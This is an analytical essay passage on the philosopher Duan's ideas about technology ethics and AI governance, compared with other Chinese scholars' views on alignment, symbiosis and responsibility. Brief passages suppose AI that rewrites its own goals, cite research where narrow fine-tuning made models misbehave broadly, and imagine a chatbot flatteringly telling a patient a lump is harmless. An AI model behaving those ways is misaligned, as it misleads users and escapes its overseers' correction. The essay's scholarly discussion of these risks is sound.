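The method is weaker against the risks that concern Duan most. A trial with fifty people at one door will reveal false matches and long queues, but not what happens when every building in the city has a scanner and someone connects the logs. Structural effects often appear only at scale, when the technology is already becoming hard to change. Duan's demand for continual updating helps because it extends responsible innovation past a product's launch, but updating a norm does not by itself make an installed system easier to change.

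Chen and colleagues are more specific than Duan about method. Their "internal" route is to build moral considerations into the design, and they take three methods for this from the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek. Designers can imagine how a product will affect people in different settings, stakeholders can help assess the design, and teams can simulate its use, perhaps in virtual reality. The "external" route is to judge technology by its consequences and regulate it from outside. Their example is image recognition, which could lead to fraud, identity theft and breaches of privacy.

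All three dangers are misuses, but the building's employer might commit none of them and still gain a new power over the workers. Duan's structural account adds this possibility to the framework. Verbeek's methods, in turn, would give Duan's groups specific tasks when they meet.

The two approaches also differ over agreement. Chen and colleagues want the parties to negotiate a moral consensus and carry it into every stage of the technology. They connect this with a Chinese tradition of governing technology by morality (以道驭术), which they find in Confucian, Daoist and Mohist thought. This tradition is an awkward model for consultation, since one of their Confucian sources, the *Book of Rites*, prescribes death for people who confuse the public with strange devices. Chen and colleagues do recognize that conditions have changed since ancient China, when they say ethics was strong and technology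 weak, and they argue that ethics must now act as a mediator. Duan's provisional norms suit that role better than a fixed consensus would, though they are also easier to disregard.

### Firm boundaries from provisional norms

Duan asks for ethical boundaries but also treats every norm as a working assumption. These two positions may conflict, because a company that wants to cross a boundary can always argue that it is due for an update.

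Duan can treat a rule as both firm and open to revision, provided that being open to revision does not make it weak. A speed limit binds every driver today even though the legislature may change it next year. It stays firm because drivers cannot revise it while they are driving. Duan's groups would need a similar rule that the people who want an exception do not decide on it alone.

Some norms may also need to be firmer than others. In *应对“科林格里奇困境”*, Guo Li and Shang Bowen (2023) propose combining a "rigid bottom line" with "flexible boundaries" for financial technology. The building could ban the sale of face data outright and set a limit on storage that its governing group reviews every year.

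This does not settle what belongs in the rigid part. Ma Jie's *科技伦理审查的适应性机制研究* bases ethics review on reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the American philosopher John Rawls. Reviewers compare their judgements about cases with moral principles and background theories, and adjust each in the light of the others. Ma wants this continual adjustment to replace static compliance, but also to accumulate stable judgements. A norm could then belong in the rigid part if it has survived many rounds of criticism, as the rule against experiments on people without their consent has.

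New technologies have not been through such rounds. Duan's best reply is probably to apply his own principle of proportionality, so that the harder a harm is to undo, the harder it is to relax the rule against it. People can change a stolen password but not their face, so the rules on storing facial data should be among the hardest to loosen. The abstract lists the five proposals without making this connection. Making it would let Duan set firm boundaries without claiming that they are eternal.

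### Who shapes the perception of risk

The other difficulty is political. If people's perception of risk can be changed, and a less worried public gives innovators more freedom, companies and governments have a reason to change the perception without reducing the risk. The owner of the building, for example, might reduce opposition either by deleting the entry log or by putting up friendly posters about safety, and the posters would cost less.

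In his 2008 chapter, Duan describes the parties with the most knowledge and power as dominating the others, and in his talk he warned that social media platforms may find ways to control human emotion and public opinion. Yet in the 2025 abstract he leaves the updating of norms to "relevant groups" without identifying them. Public literacy could also be part of the problem if the people who teach it want to sell the technology.

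Duan's talk suggests a better answer than the abstract does. In the talk, he proposed confronting the anxieties that surveillance causes and using them to influence how society imagines its technological future. Each person, in his view, should think about what sort of future they want. On this account, fear of a scanner is evidence of what people value, and officials should not treat it merely as an error to correct through education. Open governance would then have to let public perception change the technology, as well as the other way around. A practical test is whether the workers grew calmer after seeing the storage rules and the list of people with access, and whether they could still have refused.

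Duan is less clear about that last condition. He told the forum that if future society is certain to be one of data and AI surveillance, people will need a new social contract to balance progress and risk. But a contract that starts by accepting surveillance leaves the weaker party little to bargain with. The workers could negotiate how long the log is kept, but not whether to have one. To follow his own principle of proportionality, Duan would have to let them ask first whether the building needs the scanner.

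Chinese institutions are now working on similar questions. China's first national academic society for the ethics of science and technology held its founding meeting at Fudan University on November 27 and 28, 2026 (*凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理*, *Science and Technology Daily*, 2026). Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of CASS, said at the meeting that the field lacks action more than consensus, because its principles come without concrete measures. Jiang called for distributed governance by the market, society and citizens, with the government in charge of the most important prohibitions. This resembles the combination of firm and flexible rules that Duan's approach needs.

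The society's members are researchers and institutions that work on ethics and governance. An official of the national science association hoped it would bring together government, universities, industry and the wider society. Its first president, Mei Hong of Peking University, announced plans to study norms, promote standards, advise policymakers and popularize science. In the newspaper's account of those plans, the public's clearest role is to receive education, which is much less than having a say in the standards.

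## Human–machine relations and competing views of AI governance

In Duan's account of governance, the groups that update norms are made up of people, but he has also written about machines as participants in creative work. In *Lifelong Creativity Cultivation in the Era of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the deep technologization project, Duan and Yu Meng (2024) mainly discuss education but also explain how they expect people and machines to work together.

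### Machines as creative subjects

Duan and Yu argue that generative AI is changing from a tool into a creative subject with some independence. They think the debate about whether AI is "really" intelligent has stalled because it takes human intelligence as the standard, so they compare functions instead. People and language models both absorb material and produce new content, but they do it so differently that Duan and Yu call the two intelligences "parallel".

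Duan and Yu use the board game Go as an example. A human player may give up a corner to gain influence over the rest of the board, while a program makes the same move only because it offers the best chance of winning. They say that people need ideas like "influence" because they cannot calculate far ahead, whereas a program can calculate even to the last move. This is wrong about Go, which has far too many possible games for a program to calculate them all. Go programs estimate how promising a position is, which is closer to a player's intuition than Duan and Yu allow.

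Because people and AI produce similar things, they compete for the same work. Duan and Yu compare this with the camera, which drove painters of realistic pictures towards new styles and created the profession of photographer. They also expect cooperation, with people supplying the question, the overall goal and the judgement of results, and AI supplying wide knowledge and many alternatives.

Duan and Yu write that understanding between people and machines will become as important as understanding between people, but their examples only cover people understanding machines. They say users should learn what their AI does well, what it can do alone and where it needs supervision or correction, much as they once learned to use a phone.

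Duan and Yu take their standard for machines from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who objects that AI systems do not know what they are talking about. To know this, a system would have to know that its symbols represent a world, and defer to that world. Duan and Yu conclude that AI creativity needs calibration against the world, and they regard this calibration as the purpose of alignment engineering.

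This idea of alignment is unusual because the term normally means agreement with human values. Suppose a patient wants to hear that a lump is harmless, and a chatbot says so without good grounds. The patient may rate the answer highly, but it fails Duan and Yu's test. The test is incomplete, however, because calibration to the world doesn't determine which purposes a machine should serve. A chatbot with perfectly accurate knowledge could still help a burglar find empty houses.

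### Who is responsible

Duan and Yu do not claim that machines have rights or duties, though the word "subject" may suggest it. They compare today's generative AI to a baby that needs people to set its goals and values, and they think it could create autonomously once people have screened out the possible ethical risks. This implies that responsibility now lies with the people who set the goals and judge the results. Duan and Yu do not say whether a machine would ever become responsible for its own conduct, as a baby does when it grows up.

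They do expect AI to make many important decisions, so they consider judgement the soul of human creativity. Their discussion of patents shows how hard that judgement may be. An invention can be patented only if it is not obvious to someone skilled in the field. A human examiner may know too little to tell whether an AI invention is obvious, while an AI examiner with almost all human knowledge might find every AI invention obvious. The human examiner could be formally responsible for a decision without being able to evaluate it.

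Duan and Yu recommend education that combines scientific knowledge with reflection on the purposes and limits of technology. That would help people decide what patents are for, but it would not give an examiner enough knowledge to assess a difficult case. A society could instead change the test for a patent, which would suit Duan and Yu's view that society should choose the purpose of creativity rather than leave it to technology.

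Other Chinese authors discuss moral status more directly. Li (2024), in *Ethical Reflection on Human-Machine Relationship in the Age of Intelligence*, holds that ethical relations and laws belong only to humanity, even if superintelligent AI appears. Luo and Li, in *The Possibility of Responsibility Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, regard AI as a "quasi-subject" because it influences how people perceive moral questions and act on them, but they still want to build ethical principles into both the technology and its governance, with several parties sharing the work. AI can therefore influence moral conduct while humans remain responsible for it.

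*Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang Qingfeng and colleagues, 2026), the Fudan study of superintelligence on which Duan was an adviser, goes further by proposing ethical contracts with robots. The "social contract" in Duan's talk was about balancing technological progress and risk, and he did not make machines a party to it.

### Chen Xiaoping on neutral research

If people are responsible, it matters when their responsibility begins. Chen Xiaoping, the roboticist who spoke at the same Hangzhou forum as Duan, separates research from application. According to the Berggruen Institute, Chen counts the study of deep learning algorithms as research because ordinary users cannot use an algorithm by itself. He counts developing a neural network trained on data from a particular field as application because the network can provide a service. He considers research and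 its direct results usually value-neutral and wants research and application regulated separately.

Duan's 2025 proposal for ethical boundaries on inquiry seems to contradict this, but some of the disagreement is about classification. A project to infer political loyalty from faces would produce a trained network, so under Chen's view it could be regulated as an application. Chen also says "usually", which allows exceptions.

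The real disagreement is about research that is dangerous before anyone makes a product from it. A possible example comes from Duan and Yu, who write that if AI could make and change its own rules, it could reach the threshold of an intelligence explosion, in which its abilities grow very fast. They think this would raise the risks to an unprecedented level. If they are right, researchers could create the danger in a laboratory, and regulation that started with the product would come too late. Duan and Yu do not use the example to argue for limits on research.

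The idea that algorithms are neutral is also questionable. Sun and Wang (2026) argue in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm* that designers' cultural backgrounds and preferences enter AI through its overall design, training data and algorithmic structure. This is convincing for data and goals but less so for a general method of adjusting a network's weights, which a hospital and an arms manufacturer can both use. Wang Qian and Zhang Wei's *The “Possibility” and “Oughtness” of AI Development* starts from the principle that people should not do everything that is technically possible. It calls for assessment in advance, followed by governance that changes with the technology and periodic reflection. This approach avoids labelling each project as research or application, though somebody still has to decide which projects need assessment.

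Chen blames the worst ethical problems more on an innovation system that combines market factors for profit than on technology. Care for the elderly, for instance, may attract too little investment because the returns are low. He argues that adding ethical rules to this system can improve data security or the fairness of an algorithm, but cannot remove deeper conflicts between commerce and ethics. He wants innovation for public justice, which would combine market and non-market factors. Like Duan, he looks for the deeper risks in the way society organizes technology.

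### Alignment or symbiosis

Agreeing on the social causes of risk does not settle what values to give machines. Xia (2025), in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, traces the idea of value alignment to stories such as that of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter. Xia thinks a machine that took a wish so literally would lack the common sense to recognize unspoken intentions, rather than be too intelligent.

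Developers can try to represent human values in a system through rules or labelled examples, or they can reward behaviour that people approve of. Xia doubts that either method can supply enough common sense, because much of it is practical skill that nobody has written down. A carer, for example, learns to adjust a movement when a patient shows discomfort.

A machine must also recognize which facts matter. Xia illustrates this with a thought experiment by the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. Each of three robots has to fetch a battery from a room, but the battery is on a cart with a time bomb. The first robot pulls out the cart, and the bomb comes with it. The second works through the consequences of its actions, including whether the room will change colour, until the bomb explodes. The third is still sorting relevant consequences from irrelevant ones when time runs out.

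Duan and Yu are more optimistic about common sense. They write that large models have partly overcome the lack of world knowledge that once held back machine creativity. This weakens Xia's argument wherever the knowledge can be put into words. A chatbot can now explain how far to stand from a stranger in a lift, which is one of Xia's examples of unwritten knowledge. The example of the carer supports Xia's argument better, because describing a gentle movement is much easier than making one.

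Xia's moral objections do not depend on what models can do. People disagree about values and change them over time. Xia takes the point about change from Liu Yongmou, another adviser to the Fudan study. A single ethic for machines could also strengthen dominant groups or give more power to whoever operates the machines.

Xia would give machines vulnerable bodies to solve the problem of common sense. An organism has to keep itself alive, so some things are good for it and others bad, and Xia thinks values begin there. But a machine with interests of its own might develop values hostile to people. Xia's answer is value symbiosis, which rests on mutual benefit and mutual recognition.

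Mutual benefit means that people and machines each do better when the other thrives. Xia suggests keeping people and machines in separate niches, based on the ecological idea that two species competing for the same resources may not both survive. Machines could occupy deserts, or do heavy and dangerous work while people write poetry and philosophy. People could also keep control of something machines need, such as electricity.

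On Duan and Yu's account, the division of work is already out of date because generative AI competes with designers, writers and film directors. The desert proposal is also hard to reconcile with Xia's claim that people cannot implant values in autonomous machines, since it involves making machines prefer deserts. Giving machines that preference would require at least some alignment, and without the preference nothing would keep them in the desert.

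Xia intends mutual recognition to cover conflicts that material benefit cannot settle, such as those over religion or political belief. People and machines would accept each other's distinct purposes as valuable in themselves, which Xia thinks would require some shared experience. The principle does not settle whether people should accept a machine's purpose if that purpose is to harm them. Xia applies alignment to today's limited AI and symbiosis to a future superintelligence, so the two are compatible.

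Sun and Wang worry that AI is already shaping human values. In what they call "reverse value alignment", people first trust systems that only appear to share their values, then rely on AI when forming their own values, and finally treat whatever resembles AI's way of thinking as superior. One early sign is that people phrase their questions like a program to suit a chatbot.

This directly challenges Duan and Yu, who want users to learn how AI works and adapt to it. But adapting a question is harmless if the user still judges the answer. Duan and Yu also warn that AI's quick suggestions may narrow people's imagination from the start. A user whose imagination has narrowed may not notice what is missing, a problem that also affects Duan's earlier ethics of the self.

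As a remedy, Sun and Wang propose balancing two subjects, human and AI. They grant that AI is still only a quasi-subject and treat it as equal only at the level of ideas. In practice, they would include AI in the chain of social responsibility and subject it to supervision and even sanctions, so that fewer harms go unaddressed. They would also make each system finite by limiting its lifespan, abilities, resources and social influence. A "decay function" could gradually reduce a model's performance until it stopped working.

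These limits could be useful, especially a cap on computing power or an assessment of how widely a system is spreading. But they don't require treating both humans and machines as subjects, and a machine whose lifespan humans set is hardly an equal partner. Sanctions are also less useful than they sound. If a medical model causes an injury, switching it off may protect the next patient, but only a person or an organization can pay compensation. Including the model in the chain of responsibility could even let its maker shift blame onto it.

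A 2026 reply to the critics, *An Analysis of Meta-value Norms in Artificial Intelligence Value Alignment*, keeps alignment but adds a higher-order norm. The criterion is whether a way for humans and machines to live together could become universal. Under this norm, every specific value or behaviour is incomplete and open to revision, but anyone who revises it must give the fullest possible reasons. The paper therefore treats symbiosis and a related approach based on reasons as parts of alignment.

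The norm withstands the objection that values differ and change, because it does not fix a list of values. It is less helpful when both sides have good reasons. Suppose a family wants a care robot to report every missed pill, and the elderly resident wants privacy. Either arrangement could become universal, so someone still has to decide between them. Duan's provisional norms in the 2025 abstract are also open to revision, though he does not offer a single criterion above them.

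Duan fits neither camp neatly. He and Yu accept alignment as a task but reject a human-centred view of intelligence, and they write that people and AI will be unable to do without each other. Like Xia, they use the word "symbiosis" (共生), but they apply it to the way education in science and the humanities develops together with human creativity, so the shared word is not evidence that they support Xia.

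### The model and its setting

Disputes about alignment assume that a machine's values matter a great deal. Peter Hershock argued at the Hangzhou forum that most AI ethics guidelines deal with design accidents and misuse, which he calls risks of tools. Professional codes and laws may be enough to address those risks. He sees the risks of technology as lying in relations between people and needing a wider public response.

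Duan's talk at the forum gives the example of a data system that labels anyone who watches Argentine football as male because more men than women watch it. If 80 of 100 viewers are men, the label is right 80% of the time but wrong about every woman. Duan compares such guesses to the "as if" philosophy of Hans Vaihinger, who held that ideas can help people find their way in the world without being copies of it. A platform can profit from the label whether or not it fits a particular person.

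Better engineering could correct the label, but Duan doubts that technical solutions are enough. He warned of "machine bureaucracies" and of techno-solutionism, the belief that technology can solve social problems by itself, but said in the same talk that technology could help governance deal with many problems more efficiently.

Risks in the model and risks in its setting can also combine. Sun and Wang cite 2025 research by Truthful AI and University College London, in which further training on a narrow coding task made apparently aligned models misbehave much more widely. They conclude that alignment is far more fragile than people expected. A company that adapts a model for its own purposes could therefore unintentionally damage the developer's alignment work. The fault would be in the model, but it would result from how the two organizations divided the work, so both would have to bear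 responsibility.

The best example in support of Duan's emphasis on society is a harm that occurs even when every model works as intended. Duan and Yu write that AI makes individual creators more productive, especially less skilled ones, but that the creativity of the whole group falls as more people use it. Suppose ten writers each have a different plot, and an AI system helps all of them write a better story but steers them towards the same three plots. Readers then have three plots instead of ten, even though every writer is satisfied and every answer was helpful.

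Duan and Yu call this decline inevitable, which is too strong. Developers could make a system offer different ideas to different people, and writers could use it only for editing. But testing one conversation at a time would not reveal the decline, so someone would have to compare what the whole group wrote before and after it adopted the system.

Duan locates some dangers in society, but he and Yu also take seriously the risk from AI that can change its own rules. Duan's article on artificial general intelligence advises making human intelligence more adaptable. This advice makes sense for the writers, who can change how they use AI, but it is much less useful against a system that rewrites its own goals, because people may adapt too late.
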